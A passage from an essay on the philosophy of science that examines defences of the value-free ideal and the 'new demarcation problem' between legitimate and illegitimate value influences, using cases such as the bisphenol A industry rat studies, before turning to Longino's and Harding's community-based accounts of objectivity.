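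Du Bois's other reason for the ideal would hold even if nobody noticed researchers breaking it. He thought that a democracy decides well when information reaches many people who can each use it. A researcher who passes on only the findings that suit her preferred policy keeps others from working out a better one. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, conclude that Du Bois's case for the ideal may ultimately be about knowledge more than trust.

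Torsten Wilholt replies that a scientist cannot work out how to handle inductive risk just from wanting the truth. William James had pointed out that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. A pathologist with a borderline slide may care only about the truth and still not know which mistake to risk. Wilholt is right, but much of Du Bois's argument still holds, because the pathologist can publish every result, including the ones she dislikes, and say which slides were borderline. Du Bois's argument is therefore a stronger case for a duty to publish than for complete value-freedom.

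Greg Lusk set out a more general democratic argument in 2021, which Brown summarises. It has two premises:

1. No set of non-epistemic values should have an undue influence on coercive political decisions in a democracy.
2. If non-epistemic values play a part in the empirical justification of such decisions, their influence is undue.

It follows that non-epistemic values should play no part in that justification. Lusk himself rejects the second premise, because he thinks citizens' deliberation could produce values that scientists may properly use. Brown also doubts the first, since some values, such as those of liberal democracy, seem to belong in democratic decisions. But the first premise rules out only *undue* influence, so Brown's examples count against the second. If parliament passes a law telling a chemicals agency to err on the side of safety, and the agency's toxicologists comply,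 the influence on their work comes from an elected body. If one of them quietly applies his own fear of job losses instead, that influence has no democratic approval. The argument therefore gives a reason to object to his conduct, but it doesn't show that the toxicologists who followed the law did anything wrong.

The ideal has also served to keep citizens out of decisions. According to *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, it helped supporters of expert management treat experts' decisions as science, separate from emotional public politics. Elected officials appointed the people at the top, which gave the arrangement democratic legitimacy. A citizen who disagreed with how the experts had counted tumours could then seem to be disputing science when she was disputing a judgment about whom to protect. Defenders can blame a false claim to value-freedom, not the ideal itself. That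 is a good answer, but it requires them to oppose such claims as firmly as they oppose scientists who bring politics into their work.

### Aiming at a place nobody can reach

*Sisyphean Science* argues that scientists should try to be value-free even if nobody can succeed. Its argument depends on the idea of a bifurcation point, a step at which people with different values draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two toxicologists agree that a solvent has a 0.95 probability of being safe. One accepts that it is safe at 0.9 and the other only at 0.99, so they reach different verdicts. They can remove the disagreement by deferring the verdict, or by running more tests until the probability is above 0.99 or below 0.9. Blinding and random assignment remove a different kind of bifurcation point by taking choices away from researchers who might be biased.

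Each of these steps can cost money, delay a treatment or make a report too vague to use. Menon and Stegenga therefore expect scientists to stop short of full value-freedom, at a "minimal value state" where the drawbacks of going further would be too great. They still argue for aiming at the ideal rather than at this state, because nobody knows what the state is and new methods keep changing it. For instance, before the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced randomised experiments, researchers could hardly see the bias that randomisation removes.

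They compare the situation to a search for treasure in a featureless desert. A friend has buried the treasure at the reachable point closest to a big red rock. The rock is full of snakes and surrounded by a deep crevasse, so the searcher can't reach it and wouldn't want to. Her best plan is still to walk towards it until she can get no closer.

However, a straight walk may bring her to the crevasse some way from the treasure, and she may then have to move away from the rock to reach a spot closer to the treasure. Menon and Stegenga admit that the order of steps can matter, and they imagine researchers with enough time to try every path, which real researchers do not have. Counting bifurcation points is also a crude measure of distance because, in the dioxin case, the choice between a threshold and a linear dose-response model mattered far more than the reading of the slides.

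Brown objects that scientists cannot know in advance whether it is better to remove a value judgment or to make it openly, and that deciding means weighing benefits and drawbacks, which brings values back in. Menon and Stegenga reply that these decisions only limit the work from outside and do not affect what the evidence implies. For example, two teams could disagree, before seeing any data, about how precise an answer a ministry needs. This reply is fair for planning, but it helps less when a team stops testing at 0.95 because an epidemic is spreading and must say that day whether the drug works. The advice to keep removing bifurcation points does not settle what the team should say, whereas Douglas would have them consider what would happen if they were wrong. The two positions fit together better than either side suggests, because scientists can try to reduce the number of such choices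 and weigh the harms in those that remain.

Others think that pursuing the ideal does damage. Van Bouwel rejects neutrality as an aspiration in *Questioning the ideal of value neutrality*, a reply to Alex van den Berg and Tay Jeong's 2022 defence of it. Menon and Stegenga accept the feminist critics' warning about shared values that nobody notices, and reject any version of the ideal on which scientists act as if science were already value-free. On their version, scientists should bring in people with different values to help find the hidden bifurcation points. This meets the objection if scientists understand the ideal that way, but many in the critics' case studies did not.

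### What scientists may finally hold

Lacey defends value-freedom only for established knowledge, the kind found in textbooks. On his account, scientists "hold" a claim once they have removed all legitimate doubt about it, usually after a very long time. Until then they may accept it for some purpose, which he agrees can require value judgments. One of his examples of established knowledge is that viruses and bacteria cause diseases. People with different politics can agree on that, because the evidence exceeds any standard a reasonable person would set and the risk of error is too small to matter.

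Brown answers, as he does to Cassini's Bayesian defence, that much of science cannot wait for the long run. Waiting also does not help if nobody has proposed the right hypothesis. Kathleen Okruhlik argued in 1994 that scientists choose among the available hypotheses, so if these all share a mistaken assumption about women, even the fairest comparison will pick one that contains it. Lacey could say that a theory without serious rivals remains open to legitimate doubt, but somebody still has to notice that a rival is missing, and people often notice because their values differ from those of the researchers.

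Even so, Lacey's distinction is worth keeping. A ministry may restrict a solvent that has a one in five chance of causing cancer, but this does not justify writing in a textbook that it causes cancer.

Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht make a related distinction between an ideal for knowledge and a rule for what scientists should do all things considered. They argue that an ideal fails completely only if it does not serve its own goal, and that a clash with another ideal does not refute it. The philosopher Susan Wolf, for example, argued that a life devoted entirely to morality would leave out other good things, but moral goodness can still be an ideal. Likewise, they think Douglas has found a conflict between objectivity and the duty to protect people, but has not shown that social values would improve objectivity.

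Brown replies that an ideal for science ought to guide scientists, so its defenders concede the practical question when they allow that scientists must sometimes consult non-epistemic values. But an ideal can still create obligations when other values outweigh it. A doctor who breaks a promise to a friend in order to treat an emergency acts rightly but still owes the friend an explanation. Similarly, a pathologist who classes borderline slides as tumours out of concern for public health may owe her readers a record of which slides they were.

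### Turning the critics' arguments on themselves

The case against the ideal relies heavily on case studies, which are themselves inferences from incomplete evidence. Hudson (2025), in *Meta-Problems for the Values in Science Thesis*, applies the critics' arguments to their own work. Longino inferred that anthropologists had made unstated assumptions that favoured men. If values must fill the gap between evidence and conclusion in anthropology, they presumably fill the gap in her inference too. Douglas relied on facts about dioxin, for example that regulators will allow too much of it if pathologists report too few tumours. Hudson argues that if people accept such facts partly because of their values, anyone with different values can reject both the facts and her conclusion. If values are not involved, her argument starts from value-free judgments. He concludes that the critics must either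 argue in a circle or accept some form of the ideal.

Douglas can accept that her premises are value-free, because she never claimed that every judgment depends on social values. Her argument covers choices in which the evidence leaves real doubt and a mistake could foreseeably hurt people. One of her premises, that three readings of the same slides produced three sets of numbers, is not in doubt. Hudson anticipates this reply and says that critics would then have to spend much of their effort identifying value-free claims, so they might as well support the ideal. But finding some value-free claims does not show that social values are never needed in science.

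His argument about mixed claims is weaker. He suggests that "well-being is a mixed concept" is arguably a mixed claim itself, so that people may accept or reject it according to their values. But a description of a value-laden word need not be value-laden itself; for example, a linguist who says that "cruel" expresses condemnation is not condemning anyone.

Hudson's best point is that telling scientists to weigh social consequences might make science worse, for instance if they weigh them badly. By the critics' own reasoning, this risk of error should make them careful about recommending it. The reasoning applies equally to the opposite advice, since pathologists who ignore consequences can also do harm. Still, which advice works better is an empirical question, and cases that philosophers picked to illustrate an argument cannot settle it. Hudson's argument is a serious problem for anyone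 who thinks that values shape all scientific reasoning, but it does little to undermine Douglas's position.

### Whether concern for harm lowers the standard

Paul Hoyningen-Huene argued in 2023 that inductive risk is no serious threat to the objectivity of science. He calls a report objective if the person who makes it adds nothing that distorts it. On this definition, value-freedom is one way of achieving objectivity, but a scientist who lets a value in becomes less objective only if the value distorts the report.

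Hoyningen-Huene's main example is the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, which Rudner had also wondered about. According to a 1976 book that Hoyningen-Huene quotes, none of the physicists put the chance that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire above about one in three million. Those odds would have satisfied them in ordinary research, but they wanted to be surer because the whole earth was at stake. He thinks that concern for human life can only make scientists more demanding about evidence.

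He is right about hypotheses on which scientists can suspend judgment. They can demand more evidence than usual that a solvent is safe without demanding less evidence that it is dangerous, and draw no conclusion if the evidence meets neither standard. But a pathologist who must put every slide into one of two classes cannot be stricter about both. If she needs more evidence to write "no tumour", she needs less to write "tumour". A separate category for borderline slides would only pass the choice on to somebody else. His argument is a good reason not to equate values with distortion, but it does not defend the value-free ideal, since it allows social values to affect how much evidence scientists require.

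### Does openness about values cost trust?

Du Bois's argument from trust depends on a prediction about the public. Menon and Stegenga, who use a version of the argument, concede in a footnote that the prediction may not hold everywhere. Kevin Elliott and three colleagues tested part of it in 2017 in two online experiments, with about 500 Americans in each. Participants read about a scientist who had studied bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics, and concluded either that it harms people or that it does not. The scientist prioritized public health, prioritized economic growth or mentioned no values. In one experiment, the scientist also recommended a policy. Stating a value tended to make the scientist seem less credible, but the effect varied with whether participants shared the value, whether the conclusion went against it, and whether the scientist recommended a policy.

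Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated the design in 2022 with about a thousand American adults and found that disclosing values did not generally reduce trust in a scientist. Participants trusted a scientist who put public health first more than one who put economic growth first, whichever they preferred themselves. They also trusted a scientist more if the scientist concluded that BPA is harmful.

Brown cites the replication as evidence against the argument from trust, and it does count against the claim that people distrust any scientist who admits having values. But in both studies the scientist only stated a value. Participants did not learn that it had affected how the scientist counted tumours or how much evidence the scientist required. People may like a toxicologist who cares about public health and still object if she says that this affected her results. The experiments therefore do not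 directly test the influence that the ideal forbids.

Open partisanship can damage trust in a scientific journal. In a 2023 study, Floyd Zhang surveyed about 4,000 Americans and told some of them that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them wanted its information about COVID-19. But endorsing a candidate is very different from choosing a cautious significance level.

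Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries and reported in 2025 that trust in scientists was moderately high and that a majority wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking. Their support for this may depend on which policies the scientists favor. According to Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026), research in several European democracies has found that citizens value experts' independence and credentials but disapprove of their role in policy when it goes against the citizens' own interests and values. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* describes a similar pattern, in which trust in science is generally high but follows political preferences in policy disputes.

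This partly supports Du Bois. Where the public is divided, scientists who act on one side's values can expect to lose the other side's trust. Yet if people judge experts partly by whether the conclusion suits them, a value-free scientist will also lose some people's trust. Menon and Stegenga also reject trust that scientists win by describing their work as more value-free than it is.

### Failed defences or answers to another question?

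Brown reviewed many of these defences and thinks they all fail. He separates the question of whether non-epistemic values should ever influence the internal stages of science from the question of how scientists should manage that influence. He treats the first as a yes-or-no question, so in his view anyone who permits some influence has given up the ideal. He thinks the best defences address the second question instead. On this view, Menon and Stegenga's proposal and the democratic arguments give useful advice about managing values, but it is misleading to call them defences of the value-free ideal.

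Menon and Stegenga answer that all goals come with limits. A coach who tells a sprinter to run as fast as she can is not telling her to take drugs, but speed is still the goal.

Brown is right about the absolute version of the ideal. None of the arguments from democracy, long-run knowledge or self-application disproves a premise of the argument from inductive risk, and deferral, which does challenge one, works for only some of the choices scientists make. But his two questions leave out a disagreement about whether scientists should, by default, need a special reason to let a social value affect a conclusion. If they do, a pathologist with borderline slides will first look for a better stain, ask a colleague or report two counts. If they don't, she may go straight to asking which error would be worse. Brown objects that nobody can know which course is better before looking at a particular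 case. That is true, but a presumption is useful precisely when people do not yet know the details, as when courts presume that a defendant is innocent.

As a presumption, the ideal limits how the pathologist may use her values. She has to publish counts that weaken the case for the policy she favours, and she may not settle a publicly disputed question by her private preference without saying so. If a better method is practical and would make the value judgment unnecessary, she should use it. If she classed doubtful slides as tumours only to be cautious, later researchers should not treat her count as an established fact about dioxin. She can follow most of these rules even under time pressure. If she must advise a ministry next week, she still has time to report both counts.

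## Telling acceptable from unacceptable value influence

If a pathologist counts a doubtful slide as a tumour because she worries about public health, a value influences her results, but most critics of the value-free ideal would excuse her. A toxicologist at a plastics manufacturer may then ask why his worry about the company's income should not affect how he designs a study. In *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, Resnik and Elliott (2023) admit that accepting some influences of this kind and rejecting others looks hypocritical.

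Defenders of the ideal could simply define biased science as science influenced by non-epistemic values. People who give up the ideal need another account of bias. Sikorski (2024) argues in *Values, Bias and Replicability* that this is a reason to keep the ideal. He thinks that anyone who accepts the influences it forbids must also accept funder bias and other questionable practices as legitimate science.

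Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt (2022), in *The new demarcation problem*, gave the difficulty its name. The old demarcation problem, which Karl Popper made famous, was how to tell science from pseudoscience. The new one is how to tell legitimate from illegitimate influences of values within science. Holman and Wilholt did not offer a solution. They sorted the existing proposals by where each looks for legitimacy, and Resnik and Elliott define the five resulting types as follows:

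- On axiological approaches, an influence is legitimate if it promotes the right values.
- On functionalist approaches, it is legitimate if the value plays the right role in the inquiry.
- On consequentialist approaches, it is legitimate if it achieves particular effects or aims.
- On coordinative approaches, it is legitimate if researchers, their colleagues and the public coordinate in a way that lets them discuss and manage the values.
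- On systemic approaches, it is legitimate if the scientific community is organised so that its members examine such influences critically.

They also proposed a standard for judging the answers. Holman, in a talk also called *The New Demarcation Problem*, explains it with G. K. Chesterton's advice not to take down a fence before finding out why somebody put it up. The value-free ideal was meant to get scientists to pursue the truth (veracity), to produce results that anyone could use, even for purposes the researcher had not foreseen (universality), and to build a trustworthy body of knowledge with broad social legitimacy (authority). A replacement has to serve these three purposes too, or its supporters have to show that any purpose it does not serve was never worth serving or no longer matters. Holman thinks no current proposal serves all three.

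His example is Primodos, a hormone product doctors once used as a pregnancy test. A woman took a large dose and bled if she was not pregnant. When people raised concerns about birth defects, British regulators tried to take values into account while keeping their findings truthful, usable and authoritative. When the government declassified the records about fifty years later, the way regulators had handled values made people suspect a cover-up.

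### Rats that did not respond to oestrogen

A case from Wilholt's *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009) has become a standard test for these proposals. It concerns bisphenol A, a building block of polycarbonate, a hard, clear plastic that manufacturers used for baby bottles and other products. Bisphenol A acts like the hormone oestrogen. According to vom Saal and Welshons (2006), this was already clear in 1952, when chemists first made polycarbonate from it. Toxicologists therefore wanted to know whether the small amounts that leach into food and drink could do harm, especially before birth.

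Some industry studies tested bisphenol A on the CD-SD strain of rat, which is particularly insensitive to any oestrogen. In *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, de Melo-Martín (2024) retells how some of these studies included a positive control, a group of rats given the well-known synthetic oestrogen DES to check that the animals could show the effect the researchers were looking for. The rats on DES did not differ from the untreated ones, which should have warned the investigators that the strain was unsuitable. The investigators left the DES group out of their publications, so readers learned only that bisphenol A had not harmed the rats.

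In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted the published studies of low doses in animals. Of 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded ones did. Vom Saal was a leading critic of the industry studies, but a review published by the European Environment Agency also says that industry-sponsored and independent research in this field seem to differ strongly.

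Toxicologists still dispute how insensitive such strains are, and the dispute extends beyond industry. *Flawed Experimental Design* (2010) criticised a study by government scientists in which three low doses of bisphenol A, fed to pregnant and nursing rats, had no effect on their daughters. The critics argued that the finding of no harm was invalid because the rats did not respond to low doses of a known oestrogen either. They could argue this because the government team had published its positive control results. Philosophers ask what was wrong with the industry studies if, as Wilholt assumes, the rats really were insensitive.

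### Reasons and standards

On Douglas's account, a value plays a direct role when it is a reason in itself to accept a claim, and an indirect role when it only helps determine how much evidence is enough. She allows values a direct role in some decisions, such as refusing to run a cruel experiment, but when scientists assess a hypothesis, she allows non-epistemic values only an indirect role.

If the company's toxicologist chose the CD-SD rat because a finding of "no harm" would protect sales, his wish for that finding took the place of evidence. But he can also say he chose a test unlikely to raise a false alarm because a false alarm would deprive people of useful plastics. That sounds like an indirect role for values, and a reviewer cannot tell from his paper which explanation is true.

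Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, argues that the line is also unclear in principle, because Douglas draws it in several ways. She sometimes contrasts the direct consequences of a choice with the consequences of error. But if scientists wrongly declare a pesticide safe and cancers increase, the cancers are both a fairly direct result of what the scientists said and a result of error. She also contrasts intended consequences with those of error. But scientists who set a standard of evidence foresee what a mistake would do and decide to risk it, so in a limited sense they intend it. Elliott suggests that Douglas could count only the consequences of error as indirect, or only consequences that scientists foresee but do not intend. He thinks the distinction may still help to define an ideal but is a poor tool for policing a scientific community. The bisphenol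 A case supports both points, since a toxicologist can use the distinction to question his own motives, but his colleagues cannot see them.

Resnik and Elliott add that values can bias research even in an indirect role. Companies have manipulated experimental designs and suppressed results without anyone treating profit as evidence. Douglas can reply that she also forbids scientists to choose a method that predetermines the result, a rule close to Anderson's test for dogmatic research. The industry studies break this rule whatever the researchers' motives, because rats that do not respond even to DES would probably have looked healthy whether or not bisphenol A was harmful. But this reply relies on the rule about methods, and the distinction between direct and indirect roles adds little to it.

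Resnik and Elliott also report arguments for letting values play a direct role in some cases. If several climate models fit the data equally well, climate scientists might recommend those that best promote public and environmental health. They could leave out the models with the least warming because these would not convince the public that the problem is serious, and the models with the most because people might find them alarmist. This would be a mistake by Holman's standard, even if the scientists explained their reasons. Anyone planning a sea wall needs the models with the most warming, which this selection would leave out.

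### The conventions of a field

*The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge 2020) explains why Wilholt took the toxicologist's excuse seriously. If scientists may weigh the consequences of error, industry researchers can point to the many useful things people make from these plastics and accuse other researchers of risking too many false alarms. There are good ethical replies, for instance that cancer matters more than a shortage of plastic wrap. But toxicologists thought the industry studies were bad science, not just that the industry researchers had weighed the risks badly.

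Wilholt agreed that evidence alone cannot determine the right balance between false alarms and missed hazards. He argued that scientists still need to share some balance, because they build on results they cannot check themselves and have to know what risks their colleagues took. Drivers similarly need to agree on a side of the road, although either side would do. He called it preference bias when scientists break such conventions to reach a particular result, which leaves colleagues mistaken about the risks behind that result. Colleagues can see a breach of convention more easily than a motive. The bisphenol A studies were biased in this sense if toxicologists expected one another to use animals that can respond, or to report a positive control that failed.

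Wilholt's other example, a review of the chemical vinyl chloride, is less clear. In a study funded by a chemical manufacturers' association, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left brain cancers out of his calculation of extra deaths. His reason was that only one study had suggested a link to vinyl chloride and nobody had tested it independently. Toxicologists later rejected his conclusion and treated its acceptance as a scientific failure. But caution about an untested link is a respectable scientific convention, so it is not obvious that Doll broke any convention.

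Conventions can also be bad. Ohnesorge points out that if the field's usual laboratory animals were all insensitive to oestrogen, a company that used them would break no convention. *Exposed*, an investigation by Environmental Health News, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration insisted on using a type of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen in Clarity, a large study of bisphenol A. If the report is right, a finding of no harm would be weak evidence even if nobody at the agency wanted that result. Industrial selection can also skew a field without breaking its conventions, since a company can fund researchers whose honest methods favour its product.

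Ohnesorge therefore treats conventions as provisional. Nineteenth-century physicists had to choose mercury, air or alcohol as the standard for measuring temperature before they could show which was best. They agreed on a standard to compare readings, and later tested the substances against one another. Scientists should test other conventions in the same way. For example, drug companies break no convention by leaving an estimated 95% of first-phase trial results unpublished. If they published them all, doctors would detect more harms and be no worse at detecting benefits.

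Suppose, using invented figures, that an experiment on a responsive strain of rat finds a significant effect 90% of the time if bisphenol A is harmful and 5% of the time if it is harmless. For an insensitive strain, the figures are 6% and 5%. A toxicologist who initially gives harm a probability of 0.5 learns that an experiment found no significant effect. If the rats were responsive, the probability that bisphenol A is harmless rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90. If they were insensitive, it is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.94), which is still about 0.50, so she has learned almost nothing.

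These figures also undermine the excuse from inductive risk. Using the insensitive strain raises the chance of missing a hazard from 10% to 94% but leaves the rate of false alarms unchanged. A company that fears false alarms can instead use responsive rats and a stricter significance level. The company might reply that responsive rats react more strongly than people do, but that is an empirical claim, and the evidence is against it. Doctors gave DES to pregnant women for decades, and it caused a rare cancer in some of their daughters. Rats that do not react to DES are therefore a poor guide to how oestrogens affect people. A critic of the value-free ideal can make these points without banning values from science, which is a good answer to Sikorski.

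### Values that the public has endorsed

Wilholt's definition does not settle whose values should set the balance between errors. De Melo-Martín argues against leaving this to scientists because they have no special authority on moral and political questions, they do not represent the range of values in society, and many have commercial interests. Several philosophers therefore hold that scientists may use only values that the public or its representatives have endorsed. They suggest identifying these values through citizen panels, community advisory boards or polls held after a period of deliberation. Some would also filter out values such as racism and correct those that rest on false beliefs.

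The manufacturers' influence on these studies was illegitimate by this criterion, because nobody asked the public whether protecting sales of polycarbonate was worth a greater risk of missing a hazard. But public endorsement can only justify making a test more or less cautious, not using a useless one. If a parliament had debated the matter and decided that a shortage of cheap plastic would be worse than a small risk to health, toxicologists could have demanded stronger evidence of harm, but they still could not have learned anything from rats that do not respond.

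*Managing Values in Science* (2026), a Virginia Tech paper, raises a different problem for what it calls the Democratic Alignment Approach. It argues that if scientists systematically followed the values the public already endorses, science would become less able to help people revise and improve those values. For instance, if people worried about cancer but had never thought about whether chemicals affect fertility, toxicologists would design their studies to detect cancer, and people would never see the results that might have made them worry about fertility.

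The paper outlines an alternative, Systematic Value Pluralism, as a more promising way to secure legitimacy and trust while keeping science able to help democracies correct themselves. If this means deliberately supporting research that starts from different values, it resembles Thoma's proposal to publish several measures of inflation. Manufacturers could then design studies around their own concerns as long as others did the same. But pluralists would still need a rule about methods, because without one a study that cannot detect harm would count as another legitimate point of view.

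### The right values

Cabrera argues in *A Rawlsian Solution to the New Demarcation Problem* that the content of the values matters too. He imagines a scientist who sets his standard of evidence so that mistakes harm a racial minority instead of his own dominant group. Cabrera thinks this would be illegitimate regardless of how the value entered the work. He grants that good values are not enough, since nobody may fabricate data even to promote gender equality.

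Because people disagree about values, sometimes in ways argument can't resolve, and because taxes pay for much research, Cabrera wants principles that can be justified to everyone. He takes them from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about the world but not their own race, sex, wealth, religion or talents. Rawls thought they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone an equal right to a full set of basic liberties, and it takes priority over the second. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged most.

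Cabrera applies his approach to the Vioxx drug scandal, but it can be extended to bisphenol A. Someone who does not know whether she will own shares in a plastics company or be a baby who drinks from a polycarbonate bottle would hardly agree to a test that conceals the risk to the baby. The answer would be less clear if cheap plastic also made food cheaper for the poorest families. Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, so Cabrera has to argue that they also apply to research. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed with Rawls and thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose the highest average welfare. Resnik and Elliott fear that tying science to any one view of justice would politicise it, because libertarians, for example, would have reason to distrust the results.

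Kitcher (2024), in *The Scientist, Qua Scientist, Is an Ethical Agent*, also gives an ethical answer, but he thinks it is misleading to ask which values may enter science. People rank their desires, and the ranking changes with circumstances. During the inflation of the Weimar Republic, for example, Germans traded family heirlooms for food. Kitcher therefore asks how scientists should rank their priorities, and answers that the ranking should be ethically appropriate. During an epidemic, a researcher may skip checks that she ought to make in calmer times.

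Kitcher holds that pretending the evidence supports a claim when one knows it does not is dishonest, and defensible only in extreme circumstances such as blackmail. If the researchers behind the industry studies understood what the DES group showed, they acted wrongly in leaving it out. But Kitcher also thinks that a climate scientist who warned the public before the evidence was conclusive, out of concern for humanity, would be acting well. A company scientist who sincerely believes that a product saves lives could claim the same permission. The rule against pretending sets a sensible limit here, because it lets both scientists speak early as long as they say how incomplete the evidence is.

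### Lists of norms

Resnik and Elliott doubt that any single test will work, because philosophers failed to find one for distinguishing science from non-science, the demarcation problem. Popper held that a theory is scientific if and only if an observation could prove it false. But the conservation of energy is clearly a scientific principle, and physicists would not give it up because of one contrary experiment. Astrology is not a science, even though anyone can check its claim that Mars causes violence against crime figures. Many philosophers now describe science by a list of criteria, which a theory or field can meet to varying degrees.

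Resnik and Elliott propose judging the influence of values by how well research follows epistemic and ethical norms, such as honesty, rigour, reproducibility and openness, and the rules and procedures that put those norms into practice. This suits people who have to use research, such as a judge deciding whether to admit a study as evidence or a committee deciding whether to approve a drug, because they need to know whether the study is good enough.

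The industry studies did badly on rigour, because of the rats they used, and on openness, because they were missing the DES group that would have served as a positive control. A team that used the same rats but published its positive control would fail only on rigour. Readers of that team's study could see that it shows very little, whereas readers of the industry studies are misled. However, the verdict depends on which norms are included. Regulators have favoured studies that follow Good Laboratory Practice, a code for running and documenting laboratory work, but critics object that the code does not require the most sensitive available test.

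Some philosophers therefore prefer to leave the list of principles open. They choose the principles that suit each context and add new ones when a case shows that something is missing. This helps when scientists work with farmers, patients or other people with a stake in the outcome, because rules written for toxicology may not fit such research. But an open list gives less protection against a company that can argue its own case calls for different principles.

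### One line or several

In *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem?"* (2022), the law professor Wendy Wagner argues that people have been treating several problems as one. Drawing on fifty years of environmental and health policy, she distinguishes two of these problems. In the first, mainstream scientific advice contains value judgments that the scientific community shares but the public may not, and people need to know about them. The assumption that cancer risk falls in a straight line to zero as exposure falls is arguably an example. In the second, somebody's preferences have made research unreliable, as in the bisphenol A studies, and people need to detect it. Citizen panels might help with the first problem, but they would be unlikely to notice that a study had used an unsuitable strain of rat.

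De Melo-Martín distinguishes four worries behind the demand for a line between acceptable and unacceptable value influence. Values can distort results, scientists can impose their values on others, the public can lose trust, and the values themselves can be objectionable. She thinks only distortion and imposition justify drawing a line. People have good reason to distrust value-influenced science, she argues, only if it is distorted or imposes values on them. Objectionable values such as racism and sexism tend to distort research, and a fair procedure for choosing values would exclude them anyway. She considers the bisphenol A studies distorted, and would even if the researchers had used the same rats for an admirable cause.

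De Melo-Martín argues that other contested values present a conflict that no line between acceptable and unacceptable influence can resolve. Holman and Wilholt's test case was the Klamath Project, which supplies water to farms in the western United States from a lake with two endangered fish species. In 2001 the Fish and Wildlife Service, following the Endangered Species Act, recommended stopping deliveries to protect the fish. The National Research Council, which did not put the fish first, found no sound scientific basis for the water levels the Service wanted. If both reports were scientifically sound and both considered the people affected, de Melo-Martín sees no reason to call the values behind either of them illegitimate. She thinks the two sides have to be open about their priorities and negotiate. This is persuasive, but "no sound scientific basis" also sounds like a finding about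 evidence, not just a difference in priorities. Farmers and conservationists could not negotiate well unless the Council explained how much evidence it had demanded.

The table compares the industry studies with a variant in which a regulator with no stake in the result openly chooses the same rats.

| Criterion | Industry studies with the DES group left out | Regulator openly using the same rats |
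|---|---|---|
| Douglas's direct and indirect roles | Illegitimate if the wish for a result drove the choice, which outsiders cannot check | No fault in the role of values |
| Douglas's rule against methods that fix the result | Illegitimate | Illegitimate if values guided the choice |
| Wilholt's conventions | Biased, if the field expected responsive animals or a report of the failed control | Not biased |
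| Ohnesorge's test of performance | Faulty, because the rats miss hazards and prevent no false alarms | Faulty for the same reason |
| Democratic endorsement | Illegitimate, because the public did not choose the company's priorities | Legitimate if the agency followed publicly endorsed priorities |
| Cabrera's Rawlsian rule | Illegitimate if the least advantaged bear the hidden risk | Depends on who bears the risk |
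| Resnik and Elliott's norms | Fails on rigour and openness | Fails on rigour only |

All of these approaches can condemn the company that left out the DES group, though some need further facts to do so. They disagree about the regulator because some assess people's motives or authority and others assess the experiment. Those that assess the experiment best explain why its result is worthless, and a defender of the value-free ideal can also accept their explanation. The others are more useful once a study can detect harm and somebody still has to decide how cautious it should be.

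## Objectivity as a property of scientific communities

Rules about a scientist's reasons help only if she knows what those reasons are. The biologists who assumed that women's sexual response resembles men's did not think they were making a value judgment, so asking them to examine their motives would have achieved little. Lloyd noticed the assumption because she did not share it. Many philosophers therefore treat objectivity mainly as a property of communities whose members check one another.

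Popper had already moved in this direction. In 1934 he wrote that scientific statements are objective because people can test them "inter-subjectively" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers that happened to agree with those of scientists elsewhere. Popper denied that this was fully science, because only Crusoe could correct the prejudices his own history had given him. Even if all the papers were true, Crusoe would have less reason than other scientists to think so.

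### Longino's four conditions

Longino develops this idea in *Science as Social Knowledge*, where she calls a method of inquiry "objective to the degree that it permits transformative criticism". She means criticism of background assumptions as well as of data, and criticism that can change what scientists believe. A community needs four things for this:

- **Venues.** There must be recognised places for criticism, such as journals, conferences and peer review.
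- **Uptake.** The community's beliefs must change over time in response to criticism. Politely tolerating critics is not enough.
- **Shared standards.** Critics and defenders need some common standards, such as accuracy, so that a critic can show why an objection matters to people who disagree with her.
- **Tempered equality of authority.** Qualified members must have an equal claim to a hearing, and a view should not win because its supporters have political or economic power. Longino added "tempered" in 2002, because people differ in what they know.

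Soviet genetics after 1948 failed the equality condition completely, since Lysenko's view won through Stalin's support.

In the example of the factory workers with liver cancer, suppose that every toxicologist on the team blames alcohol. A new colleague from a factory town doubts that the workers drink heavily, and a journal prints her letter although she is the most junior person in the field. She appeals to the accepted standard that researchers must check other causes before naming one, and the team then surveys how much the workers drink. The team drops its assumption if the workers drink no more than the office staff, and keeps it, now with evidence, if they drink much more.

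In Longino's account, a scientific community can be objective even though its members are not free of values. According to Elliott and Richards, she considers it better to expose value-laden assumptions to criticism from diverse perspectives than to claim value-free conclusions. Because criticism can reveal an assumption only if somebody doubts it, Longino held in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) that communities should actively cultivate dissenting points of view.

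John Stuart Mill anticipated this argument. He opposed suppressing even implausible beliefs because they may be true or partly true, and because even false beliefs can help people state true ones better.

### Harding's strong objectivity and Koskinen's risks

The philosopher Sandra Harding wanted more than open criticism among scientists. She called the usual conception of objectivity, as value-freedom, impartiality and strict methods, "weak" because a method applied to a badly framed question cannot reveal what is wrong with the question. She proposed "strong objectivity", which requires people to investigate scientists, their communities and their practices as rigorously as scientists investigate nature. Harding was a standpoint theorist. Standpoint theory, which has Marxist roots, holds that people's social position affects what they can know, and that people with little power can often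 see things that others miss.

In the solvent study, for instance, night cleaners might know that they wash out the drums by hand with the ventilation off. If the toxicologists measured the air only during the day, they would underestimate the exposure. Harding would have the toxicologists start from the cleaners' working lives instead of adding the cleaners as an afterthought.

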